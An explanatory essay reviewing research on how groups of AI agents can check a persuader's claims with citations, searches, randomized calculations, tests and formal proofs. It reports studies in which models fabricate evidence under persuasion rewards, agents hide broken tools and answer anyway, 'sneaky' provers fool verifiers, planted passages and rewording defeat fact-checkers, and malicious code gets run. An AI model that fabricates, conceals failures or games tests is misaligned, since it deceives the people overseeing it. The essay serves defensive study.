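A group that demands citations but never opens them may do worse than one that demands none. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in 220,564 prompts on general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Across seven models, adding either kind of citation consistently raised the hallucination rate, which is how often a model produces false or unfounded content. The rate rose most, by 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. In that condition, it reached 35% to 77% for general knowledge. Legal claims were less affected, and the prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference.

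The models seem to react more to the presence of a citation than to its quality. The effect was strongest for true claims, so a fake reference that nobody has tried to open can apparently disturb a model's judgment even when it is attached to a correct claim.

Much smaller cues also sway models. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), model judges compared two responses, each labeled with its origin. They favored "Expert" over "Human", "Human" over "LLM" and "LLM" over "Unknown". In a set of creative-writing comparisons, swapping labels that marked one response as new (2025) and the other as old (1950) shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of which arguments change minds with what had changed people's minds. The models favored signs of credibility and gave too little weight to novelty and emotional engagement.

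A persuader can produce such signs with almost no effort. To test model judges, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) used a single short prompt to have Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary open model, add one or two invented citations to wrong answers without changing what the answers claimed.

### Rewarding persuasion without checking the evidence

The persuaders in those tests fabricated because someone told them to. Wei and colleagues showed that a model can also learn to fabricate from training that never mentions fabrication. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to play the prosecutor in criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The prosecutor was supposed to argue from a fixed list of evidence for each case. A larger model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The reward was the rise in this probability,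 plus a small bonus for correct formatting. It did not depend on whether the prosecutor's claims appeared on the list.

When facing a stubborn juror who started at a probability of 0.1, the prosecutors at first made up about one piece of evidence per case, and more than six after 100 training steps. The juror's final probability rose from about 0.59 to 0.96 with the smaller prosecutor and from 0.47 to 0.96 with the larger one. The fabrication also carried over to two settings outside the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

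The smaller prosecutor ended up fabricating evidence in 73% of cases against a neutral juror that started at 0.5, compared with nearly all cases against the stubborn juror. This is another weakness of stubbornness as a defense, because a peer that is hard to convince but does not check evidence gives a persuader in training more reason to invent it.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B moved toward conviction when it played the juror, but it flagged the fabrications when it later audited the transcripts with instructions to find claims that the evidence list did not support. The counts depend on how accurate that audit was. Still, the contrast suggests that a checker does not have to be more capable than the peer it protects, provided it has the record and is assigned to compare claims with it.

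Some of the fabrication was probably not deliberate, so a persuader that vouches for its own sources may be sincere and still be wrong. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether claims invented by the prosecutors were true facts about the case, and the models accepted some of them. They did so more often when asked mid-trial, while still in their role, and more often after more training.

Wei and colleagues also tried to fix the persuader itself. Extra training in spotting fabrications made the prosecutors almost perfect at it, but they used about as many misaligned tactics as before. Penalizing those tactics during training cut their number by more than half, though mostly by reducing coercion, such as pressing the juror to change its belief. Distortion, which includes fabrication, was harder to remove, and the penalized models gained much less persuasive power from training. Only whoever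 trains the persuader can use these remedies, so a group that receives messages from someone else's agent can only check those messages.

Training models to argue against an opponent may give them better incentives. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models learned to argue about a text in front of a judge model, either against an opponent or alone. The study found that the debaters used more evidence from the text as they grew stronger and were more likely than the lone persuaders to learn helpful behavior. Explicit refutation did not seem to affect the judge's decisions, so a competing argument may help in some way other than by exposing bad evidence.

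Giving the persuader real sources does not make it safer either. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, put a single adversary into debates among language models. As in the test by Amayuelas and colleagues, accuracy fell by up to about 40%, and agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30%. They then looked at an adversary using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. Developers normally use this to make answers more accurate, but it could make the adversary's flawed arguments look more credible, even when the search results were poor. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help, and neither did simple defensive prompts.

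Misleading use of real sources is harder to catch than fabrication, because a persuader that searches can attach documents that pass a check for existence. A peer that reads them can notice if they are only loosely related to the claim, though even careful reading may not help if the persuader quotes them accurately but selectively.

### Letting the checker search

The checker can also look for evidence itself. Researchers have built several debate systems that use outside documents, mostly for fact-checking.

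*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DebateCV, in which one debater argues that a claim is true, another argues that it is false, and a moderator gives the verdict. Both debaters use the same documents. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ED2D, in which two teams argue fixed positions. During the debate, ED2D searches Wikipedia and labels each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral. *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) presents PROCLAIM, a system modeled on a trial. Both sides search a collection of medical abstracts about COVID-19 before and during the debate, and three judges using different models vote on the verdict.

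In Tool-MAD, the system by Jeong and colleagues, one debater searches a Wikipedia collection and the other searches the live web. The system does not assign them positions. After each round, each debater can rewrite its search queries in response to the other's answer.

| System | What the comparison isolates | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebateCV, documents chosen by human fact-checkers | Debate, compared with a single trained model | 80.4% | 83.4% |
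| DebateCV, documents found by automatic search | The same | 70.2% | 72.0% |
| ED2D, 448 claims reviewed by the fact-checking site Snopes | Searching during the debate | 74.1% | 77.9% |
| PROCLAIM, claims about COVID-19 | Searching during the debate | 74.2% | 81.7% |
| Tool-MAD, four fact-checking test sets | Each debater searching anew, compared with a fixed set of documents | – | up to 5.5% better |

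The gains are modest, and the quality of the documents can matter more than the debate. DebateCV gained 11.4 points when it received the documents that human fact-checkers had used instead of those found by an automatic search, while debating added only 1.8 to 3.0 points. In ED2D, by contrast, a structured debate without any evidence got 74.1% of the Snopes claims right, while GPT-4o answering directly with retrieved evidence got 69.4%. That may be because Wikipedia had little information on rumors from the first half of 2025.

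PROCLAIM's gain is the largest and also the least certain. Its 81.7% comes from a majority vote over three runs that scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%, a spread about twice the size of the gain. A more telling result from the same experiment suggests that new documents can keep a group from settling too early. Without searches during the debate, the three judges agreed with each other more often (their agreement beyond chance rose from 0.47 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect) but were less accurate. Shu's panels of code reviewers likewise became nearly unanimous without becoming more accurate.

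None of the gains in the table comes from a test with a dishonest participant, such as a debater that invents a source, plants one or hides an unfavorable one. In DebateCV, ED2D and PROCLAIM, one side of every debate has to argue for the wrong verdict, but an opponent always answers it and the system supplies the documents. The gains show that access to evidence helps agents that follow the rules, which is a necessary but fairly weak condition for the defense.

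DebateCV also shows that a search can find real, relevant sources without settling a claim. An earlier system that used a single model rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas, because one document gave the 2008 figure of 36%. The system had also retrieved a newer document with the 52% figure but failed to reconcile the two. A program that sorts sources by date could have flagged the problem, though it could not assume that newer sources are always better.

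When an evidence-based system gets a verdict wrong, its explanation can make readers' judgments less accurate. Han and colleagues showed people claims that ED2D had misjudged. Among those who read no explanation, 59.6% of judgments about the false claims were right, compared with 42.0% among those who read ED2D's mistaken explanation. Reading a correct Snopes article raised the figure to 81.2%, but people who read both the article and ED2D's explanation reached only 68.0%. The study tested people, and agents may respond differently. Still, for a person who has to approve a group's decision, a confident but mistaken explanation with sources attached can be worse than no explanation.

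### How an honest search goes wrong

A persuader that cannot stop its peers from searching can still influence what they find, for example through how it words its claim. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite claims in persuasive language without changing whether they were true. They measured separately whether a search still found the right Wikipedia pages and whether a checker that had the right evidence still gave the right verdict.

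Rewording hurt both the checkers and the searches. In the simpler of two test sets, random rewording cut the accuracy of a checker with the right evidence from 94% to 76%. When the attacker could try 15 kinds of rewording on the checker and use the most damaging one, accuracy fell to 16%. Two other checkers, built on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did about equally badly. Random rewording also reduced the share of correct pages among the top five search results by 16 to 17 percentage points for a keyword search and by 8 to 12 points for a search based on meaning. With the most damaging rewording, neither search found more than 9% of the correct pages.

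Replacing specific details with general expressions did the most damage, because it made the right pages hard to find and left the checker with nothing definite to contradict. Averaged over the two test sets, it cut the share of correct pages found by 54 percentage points for the keyword search and 44 for the search based on meaning. Personal attacks and distractions hardly ever got a false claim past a checker that had the right evidence.

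Evidence made the checkers accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones. The figures below cover randomly reworded claims, and only those that the main checker had classified correctly before the rewording.

| Error after rewording | Without evidence | With the right evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a false claim | 31–32% | 4–7% |
| Rejects a true claim | 22–30% | 39–45% |

A group with a strict acceptance rule might therefore reject true claims because an honest agent phrased them too enthusiastically. Leite and colleagues tested no defenses and used fairly small checkers; larger ones might do better. The worst-case figures assume an attacker that can query the checker repeatedly, so they matter most where a persuader can reword a rejected claim and resubmit it.

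An attacker can also plant documents. In *Debate to Deceive*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested passages written to mislead a fact-checking model, with Qwen3-32B as the target. The attack produced the wrong verdict in 98.8% of trials without a defense and in 98.3% with known-answer detection, which is designed to spot text that takes over a model's instructions. Known-answer detection blocked none of the 800 attacks it faced. A passage that only argues for a falsehood may contain nothing that such a defense can detect.

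Huang and colleagues checked whether the target would have made these mistakes anyway. They estimate that it already gave the attacker's verdict without a passage in 23.5% of trials, but excluding those trials barely changed the success rate. Most of the few failures had little to do with the defense: in 11 of the 1,600 trials, the attacking model declined to argue for an obvious falsehood about health. On four smaller models, none of five defenses brought the attack's success rate below 84.5%.

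The checker in these trials saw only the claim and the passage the attacker had planted. The results therefore don't show how a checker performs when it also sees honest documents, which is the situation a group should try to create.

Even after a successful search, a checker can go wrong by relying on what it learned in training instead of on the document. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A model that followed its instructions would have accepted candidates that matched the new reference and rejected the others.

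Many judges did not follow the reference they were given. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected candidate answers that matched the reference. The drops were smaller when the wrong answer was plausible, and they disappeared when the new reference agreed with the answer the model would have given on its own. Larger models did not consistently do better, but reasoning helped. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions, while its reasoning version lost 13.8. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four test sets. Detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to think step by step did not solve the problem for the affected models.

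This matters when the facts have changed since a model was trained. Suppose the old format became optional only in the latest version of the messaging library from the shop's example. A checker trained on the previous manual may reject the author's accurate report even with the new page open.

Lee and colleagues found that models ignored a document, while Huang and colleagues found that a model believed one. The studies used different tasks, but their documents also differed. The references that models ignored were bare names and terms, while the planted passages were arguments. If that explains the results, a checker may be most skeptical of short factual entries and least skeptical of persuasive prose, when it should be the reverse.

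### What a source requirement needs

Before anyone searches for evidence, an author should state a specific claim in one plain sentence and name the passage that supports it. A claim too vague for any document to contradict should count as unsupported. Because wording affects both the search and the verdict, the checker should write its own search query instead of reusing the persuader's phrasing. Leite and colleagues did not test this remedy, but it follows from the steps their attack disrupts.

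Someone other than the persuader has to open the source. The checker should then answer two questions separately: whether the document supports the claim, and whether the checker has other reasons to think the claim true or false. Answering them together risks the error that Lee and colleagues found. Operators can also use their test to screen checkers in advance, by swapping a few references for wrong ones and seeing whether the model's answers reflect the text it was given.

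Above all, the persuader must not choose the only source. A calculation shows why such a source is weak evidence. Suppose a peer thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and ten documents discuss it. Each document independently supports the claim with probability 80% if it is true and 20% if it is false.

- If the peer opens one document at random and finds support, it should raise its confidence from 50% to 80%.
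- If a persuader picks the document, it needs only one that supports the claim. It almost certainly finds one if the claim is true, and it finds one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, if the claim is false. The peer should raise its confidence only from 50% to about 53%.

The document may be genuine, accurately quoted and from a good publisher in both cases, and the only difference is who picked it. To learn something from the persuader's citation, a peer should therefore run its own search for evidence both for and against the claim. PROCLAIM does this by writing one query for each side before the debate starts.

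The peer's own search helps only if the persuader cannot influence what it returns. In the calculation, a persuader that could add documents to the collection would bias the random choice too. PROCLAIM searches a fixed set of medical abstracts, which an agent in the debate cannot edit. A team's shared folder, an open wiki or the live web offers less protection. For decisive claims, the second source should come from somewhere the persuader cannot write to and rest on separate observations. In the shop's case, five more articles that repeat the survey's figure would add no evidence for it.

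Finally, the acceptance rule has to cover inconclusive searches. PROCLAIM borrows a courtroom rule under which a claim counts as supported unless the judges agree to reject it, even when their verdict is "inconclusive". In a group with a persuader, this would reward an agent for confusing the issue. A claim whose source turns out to be weak should go back to the status it had before anyone cited a source. The shop's team would then treat the traffic claim as unverified despite the survey.

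## Checks that can be run: calculations, tests and formal proofs

To check a citation, someone has to read a passage and judge what it means, and clever wording can sway that judgment. Some claims can be checked without such a judgment. If a persuader claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97, a peer can multiply the two numbers, and the persuader's arguments won't change the result.

### Cheap to check, expensive to produce

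Many useful claims are easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying one prime number after another takes 23 divisions, but confirming them takes one multiplication. Building a timetable without conflicts can take a long search, while checking a finished one only requires comparing its entries. Finding an order that crashes the shop's server might take days, but once a peer has found one, an agent can check it in a second by sending it again.

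A small checker that takes little compute to run can therefore confirm work it could not have done itself. Eloquence does not change the result because the calculation takes only the numbers as input. The persuader can still influence which calculation the group runs and how the group interprets the result, and most of the remaining weaknesses come from this influence.

A single run can often settle a question in only one direction. One crash proves that the server can crash, but a run without a crash doesn't prove that it never will. A peer who opposes the merge could make the case by showing one lost order, while the author has to show that the code handles every order that might arrive. Authors usually offer weaker evidence than that, and the common kinds of evidence differ a lot in what they prove.

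| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing a number | The result follows from the inputs | Whether the inputs and the formula are the right ones |
| Running a test suite | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | All other inputs, and whether the expected results are correct |
| A randomized check with a proven error bound | The claim is true, apart from a known small chance of a miss | Whether this claim is the one that matters |
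| A machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement and assumptions match the claim in ordinary words |

The simplest check is to redo the calculation. If the shop's author had used the survey's 99% to calculate that 300 phones remained instead of 3,000, redoing the arithmetic would have exposed the mistake, but it could not have shown whether 99% was the right figure to use.

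### A randomized check that holds against any adversary

Suppose a persuader hands its peers two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and claims that their product is C. With 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method of multiplying them takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the claim with far less work:

1. Draw a list r of 1,000 zeros and ones at random, as if tossing a coin for each.
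2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r and compare the two answers.

A checker can test a claim that matrices A and B multiply to give C by choosing a random list r of zeros and ones, then comparing A(Br) with Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a list means adding up the matrix's columns, each weighted by the matching entry in the list. The two results always match if C is correct, and they differ at least half the time if C is wrong anywhere.

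A tiny case shows this. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the persuader claims 51 for the last number. There are four possible lists r, all equally likely:

| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
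| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Differ |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Differ |

To prove this in general, let D be the true product minus C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. The two answers differ in row i by the sum of that row's entries in D, each multiplied by the matching entry of r. If every coin toss except the one for column j is held fixed, switching that toss from 0 to 1 changes the sum by the nonzero entry, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two outcomes. At least half of all possible lists therefore expose the error.

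Twenty independent trials miss a wrong matrix product with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. They take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of what the usual method needs, and the saving is greater for larger matrices.

The proof assumes nothing about how the persuader chose C, so the check's guarantee holds even for errors designed to evade it. Even a persuader that submits a thousand wrong products has less than a 0.1% chance of getting any of them accepted.

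The guarantee depends on the persuader committing to C before anyone draws r. In the small example, a persuader that knew r would be (1, 0) could put any values in the second column undetected. The arithmetic must also be exact, because a comparison that allows for rounding errors would also accept small deliberate errors.

Similar checks exist for formulas. If an agent claims to have simplified a polynomial of degree 10, a peer can evaluate both versions at a random whole number between 1 and a million. Two different polynomials of that degree agree on at most ten numbers, so one trial has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing an error.

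Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) generalize this idea in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing an error however the model responds, which excludes questions that merely ask for clarification. They also show that a known chance can be too small to be useful. If a conference schedule has 100 requirements and violates one, checking a requirement at random finds the violation one time in 100. A reviewer who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 passed random checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, while going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks.

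Their model also allows for mistakes by the checker, which can make a weaker check the better choice. In one worked example, a person either multiplies two matrices directly or runs five of Freivalds' trials with the same total effort. The direct method is exact, but the person makes enough mistakes that the bound on the probability of accepting a false product is 6.2%, compared with 3.3% for the five trials. These figures depend on how difficult each task is assumed to be. If the direct method is assumed to be easier, both options meet the 5% target.

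### A thousand tests that miss the fault

Ordinary software tests don't provide this guarantee. Suppose a program takes a 32-bit number as input, which has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, and the program is wrong on exactly one of them. A thousand random tests would find the fault with probability 1,000/2³², or about 2 in 10 million. It would take about 3 billion random tests to have a 50% chance of finding it.

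The thousand tests of the program provide much weaker evidence than the twenty trials of the matrix product, despite the larger number of runs. An error in one entry of a matrix product changes the answer for at least half of all random lists. But a program can fail on one input and work on all the others, so a persuader can hide a fault that only appears for a single value known only to it.

Testing every possible input would show conclusively whether a program is correct. At a million tests a second, this would take about 72 minutes for a 32-bit input, but more than half a million years for a 64-bit one.

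Random tests are better at finding accidental faults. If a program passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from real use, its failure rate in that use is probably below 0.3%, since a program that failed more often would pass them all less than 5% of the time. If 1% of the shop's orders still arrive in the old format, a random sample of 1,000 live orders would almost certainly include one, and the server would fail the test. But nobody on the team can see the live traffic, so the author's test sends made-up orders in the new format, and the server would pass even if the test sent a million of them.

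Passing a check supports a claim only as far as the check covers it, and a test's coverage depends on where its inputs come from. Before giving weight to the number of passed tests, a peer agent should ask who chose the inputs and whether any of them could have shown the claim to be false.

### Who wrote the test

Even carefully reviewed tests can give wrong results. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and a model passes a problem if its fix passes tests it cannot see. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

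In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so a valid fix without a function of that name failed at once. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things not specified in the report. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

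The audit looked only at problems that a strong model often failed, so the flaw rate for the full set is probably lower. Even if every other problem were sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark as flawed. Tests that an agent writes in a few minutes are unlikely to be better than the benchmark's. It is still sensible to reject a change that fails a single test, but its author needs a way to challenge the test.

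Passing tests can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem statement did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's published release notes. The code passed the tests, but that did not show that the model could have worked out the fix from the problem statement.

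OpenAI's audit did not count how often wrong code passes. A persuader that writes both the code and the tests can easily make wrong code pass by leaving out the case that fails or recording the program's wrong output as the expected result. A peer should therefore write at least some of the tests from the claim, before reading the code, and keep them hidden until the code is final. The peer can also plant a known fault in a copy of the program and check whether the author's tests detect it.

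### Proofs and what they state

A machine-checked proof can cover every input. The author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. For many practical claims, a solver such as Z3 automatically searches for values that would make the statement false. A peer doesn't have to trust the author or follow the proof, but does have to check which assumptions the author added, because a false assumption can be used to prove anything.

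The weak point of a formal proof is the statement it proves. Suppose the shop's author proves that the new server stores every order it accepts. The proof is valid, but the new server no longer accepts orders in the old format, so the shop still loses those orders. A server that rejected every order would also satisfy the theorem. One way to test a formal statement is to check it against a program that everyone agrees is bad. If that program satisfies the statement, the statement is too weak.

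In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write their reasoning as programs for the Z3 solver and to repair them in response to its output. Because a program can run successfully without expressing what the question asked, they assessed the quality of the programs separately from the accuracy of the answers.

Proofs also cover only part of most systems. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) studies a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, written entirely by a coding agent under a developer's supervision. Besides its verified code, a compiler of this kind contains code whose output is checked on each run, unverified code, and the specification itself. Rinard built a system that tests for defects and has an agent repair them. He also looked for signs that the coding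 agent had tailored the compiler to the small set of programs used during development, but found none. When an author calls its work "verified", peers should ask which parts the proof covers.

### FormalJudge

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applied formal tools to records of agents' actions. The system breaks down whether an agent behaved properly into small factual questions. A program answers those it can read directly from the record, and a language model answers the rest, but is given only the part of the record relevant to each question. The system then writes the rules in Dafny, a language for writing programs with proofs, and the solver Z3 determines whether the facts satisfy them.

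One test used 200 tasks in which an agent had to read a file and report on it. In half the recorded runs, the researchers had broken the agent's tools or made them return irrelevant content. One agent had to summarize a briefing on media ethics, got an error instead of the document, and wrote a polished policy memo anyway. A model that only read the record judged the agent honest. FormalJudge established that a tool had failed, that the agent had produced a substantive answer, and that it had not disclosed the problem. Its rules classify that combination as deception.

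The table gives the range of accuracy across agents built on seven models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. In the middle row, the judge wrote and ran its own Python checking scripts.

| Method | Hidden tool failures | Unsafe actions | Broken user constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges directly | 61–71% | 53–72% | 59–74% |
| The model writes Python checks | 70–80% | 59–72% | 62–76% |
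| FormalJudge | 90–97% | 72–84% | 64–82% |

FormalJudge's advantage over Python on hidden tool failures probably comes mostly from the well-chosen list of questions. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to mathematical proof, arguing that a script shows only what happened in particular runs and may itself contain bugs. That is true in general, but the rules for hidden tool failures combine yes-or-no facts with "and", "or" and "not", which a few lines of Python can do just as reliably. The rule in the example also closely matches how the researchers decided which runs to label deceptive. For broken user constraints, where the rules are less closely tied to the labels, FormalJudge beat the Python checks by only 2 to 7 points.

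Breaking a judgment into small questions still helps defend a group of agents. A 7-billion-parameter judge using FormalJudge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents with more than 90% accuracy, while model judges without it did worse as the agents grew larger. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 altered an agent's actions so that they broke the user's constraints. Detection rates for some judges without FormalJudge fell below 25%, while FormalJudge's rate stayed fairly stable.

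The solver in FormalJudge is immune to persuasion because it receives only facts and no explanations. Zhou and colleagues describe the design as immune for this reason, but the model that extracts the facts can still be persuaded, because it has to read the agent's final answer to decide, for example, whether the agent disclosed a problem. They acknowledge that most of the remaining errors occur when the model breaks down the task and extracts the facts. FormalJudge also needs a genuine record of the agent's actions, which a peer reading a persuader's message may not have.

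### Running a peer's code safely

A rule that peers must run each other's tests also gives a persuader a way to run its own code on their machines. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) shows that an agent can recognize malicious code and still run it. In several experiments, a coding agent identified a program as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but then reported success to the agent in charge. That agent ordered it to run the program, which gave the attacker control of the machine.

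A peer should run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no passwords, no network access, only copies of the files, and limits on running time and memory. Isolation protects both the machine and the test result. Code that can reach the test runner could change the tests or print a false "passed", so the runner and the expected results should stay outside the sandbox.

### Training models to give checkable answers

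Many answers come with neither a test nor a formal proof. Prover–verifier training is meant to make the reasoning behind them easier to check. The approach goes back to a 2021 paper by Cem Anil and colleagues, who trained a prover to give convincing proofs that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended it to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*.

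Researchers trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then trained a larger model to play two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover was rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced it. In the next round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included these solutions and repeated the process.

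Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Larger verifiers resisted better. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the three attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the attacks kept working until round 4. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the prover could then predict its mistakes.

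People with 45 seconds per solution also got better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which had become subtler. The finding about the sneaky prover comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Training the prover to write checkable solutions reduced its accuracy to about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form while keeping its answer. With small open models, the pair got 56.9% of problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the 2024 method. That version did not let the model reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. Kim and Lee did not test whether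 people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

A group that receives messages from someone else's persuader cannot put that persuader through this training. It can use the verifier that the training also produces, which has practiced against a model trying to fool it. But this verifier is still a trained judge of arguments with no proven bound on its errors, and training it requires problems with known answers.

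### Experiments with groups of agents

The closest test of running code within a group of agents comes from Meta. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a generator agent proposed steps for cleaning up a table of data, such as putting all dates in the same format, and a critic agent challenged the proposal. The figures are for Claude Sonnet 4 and give the share of steps that applied to columns that exist in the table.

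| Arrangement | Share of valid steps | Difference from one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 81.4% | – |
| One agent that checks its own work by running code | 80.1% | −1.3 points, not significant |
| A critic that only argues | 74.3% | −7.0 points |
| A critic that runs code on the table | 81.7% | +0.3 points |
| The same critic, with a generator that accepts only objections citing specific data | 86.7% | +5.3 points |

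The arguing critic made results worse because the generator accepted its points. In a sample of transcripts, the generator agreed with 95.3% of them, and about half of the steps it added in response had no basis in the data. Running code eliminated the harm, and adding an acceptance rule produced a net gain. Giving the same tools to a single agent did not help, which supports having a different agent check the work.

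Parmar and colleagues also give a condition for when a critic helps. Let g be the share of items that the generator gets right, c the share that the critic judges correctly, and r the chance that the generator repairs an error once the critic has found it. If the generator follows the critic's advice, the critic helps when

(1 − g) × c × r > g × (1 − c)

The left side is the share of all items whose errors are repaired, and the right side is the share that were correct but are spoiled. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time and repairs half of the errors the critic flags. If the critic judges 80% of items correctly, the generator repairs 8% of all items and spoils 16%. Breaking even requires a critic accuracy of about 89%. At 95%, which running code might achieve, the generator repairs 9.5% and spoils 4%. A good generator therefore needs a very accurate critic, and a deceptive critic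 has an incentive to keep c low.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence for the defense. First, it measures whether steps name real columns, but a step can do so and still corrupt the data, and a simple program could check column names without any critic. Second, the critic made mistakes but was trying to find real errors, so it had no reason to run a misleading query and cite the result.

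Work on deliberate attacks suggests that running tests is not enough. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (2025) compared teams of coding agents under attacks that try to insert malicious code into their work. Teams with a coder, a reviewer and a tester resisted better than teams with only a coder and a tester, though they were less efficient. Adding an agent that looks specifically for security problems lowered the attacks' success further. This makes sense because malicious code can pass all its tests and also do something the tests don't check.

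A model can also reject many false arguments without running any checks. In one test, Zhang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it and accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. The figure was 9.1% when Sonnet was also told to maintain a convincing defense against a smaller model, but the difference could be due to chance. Haiku did much worse on harder questions, even when Sonnet was honest. It accepted Sonnet's first answer unchanged 32% of the time when that answer was wrong and 25% of the time when it was right. Any benefit from running checks would probably be largest on questions like these, if they involve something that can be run.

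No published study appears to isolate how much running a check weakens a persuader in a group. Most debate experiments leave such checks out. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), which studies attacks by insiders, the agents exchange only short arguments and answers before making a final choice. Nilayam and colleagues had their adversary argue for an altered version of the correct number, a kind of error that a calculation can often expose. A direct test would repeat such debates with the same persuader and questions, letting the honest agents run code in only half of them. The questions should include some that a calculation can settle and some that it cannot, because a persuader that can predict that its sums will be checked may put its false claim in the choice of formula instead.

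## Tool outputs and the record of what was checked

A test can influence a decision only if its result reaches the agents that decide. Suppose the reviewers of the shop's change are too busy to run the author's test, and the author writes, "I ran it, and all 40 test orders went through." The reviewers now have the author's description of a tool output, and its value as evidence depends on how the output reached them.

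| How the output reaches a peer | In the shop's team | What the peer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The peer sees it directly | A reviewer runs the test and reads the result | The test program |
| The peer can reproduce it | The author names the code version, the test orders and the settings | The test program, once somebody has actually repeated the run |
| It carries a signature | The test server signs the result with a key the author does not have | The test program and whoever holds the key |
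| An agent reports it | The author says that the test passed | The author |

An agent's report of a tool output is testimony, so it supports a claim only as far as the agent is honest and careful. If the agent would have written the same report after a failed run, the report gives its peers no evidence. Including the full log does not help, because the agent can invent that too. Testimony from an honest agent is still useful, but an evidence requirement has to work without peers having to trust the persuader.

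### How agents report a failed tool

Agents give false reports even when nobody has asked them to persuade anyone. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven models 200 simple tasks, such as answering a question about a file, and arranged for something to go wrong in each. The instructions did not encourage lying, and an honest agent would have mentioned the problem.

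| What went wrong | What agents did without disclosing it | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | Answered anyway | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacked the necessary information | Answered anyway | 76.4% | 55–90% |
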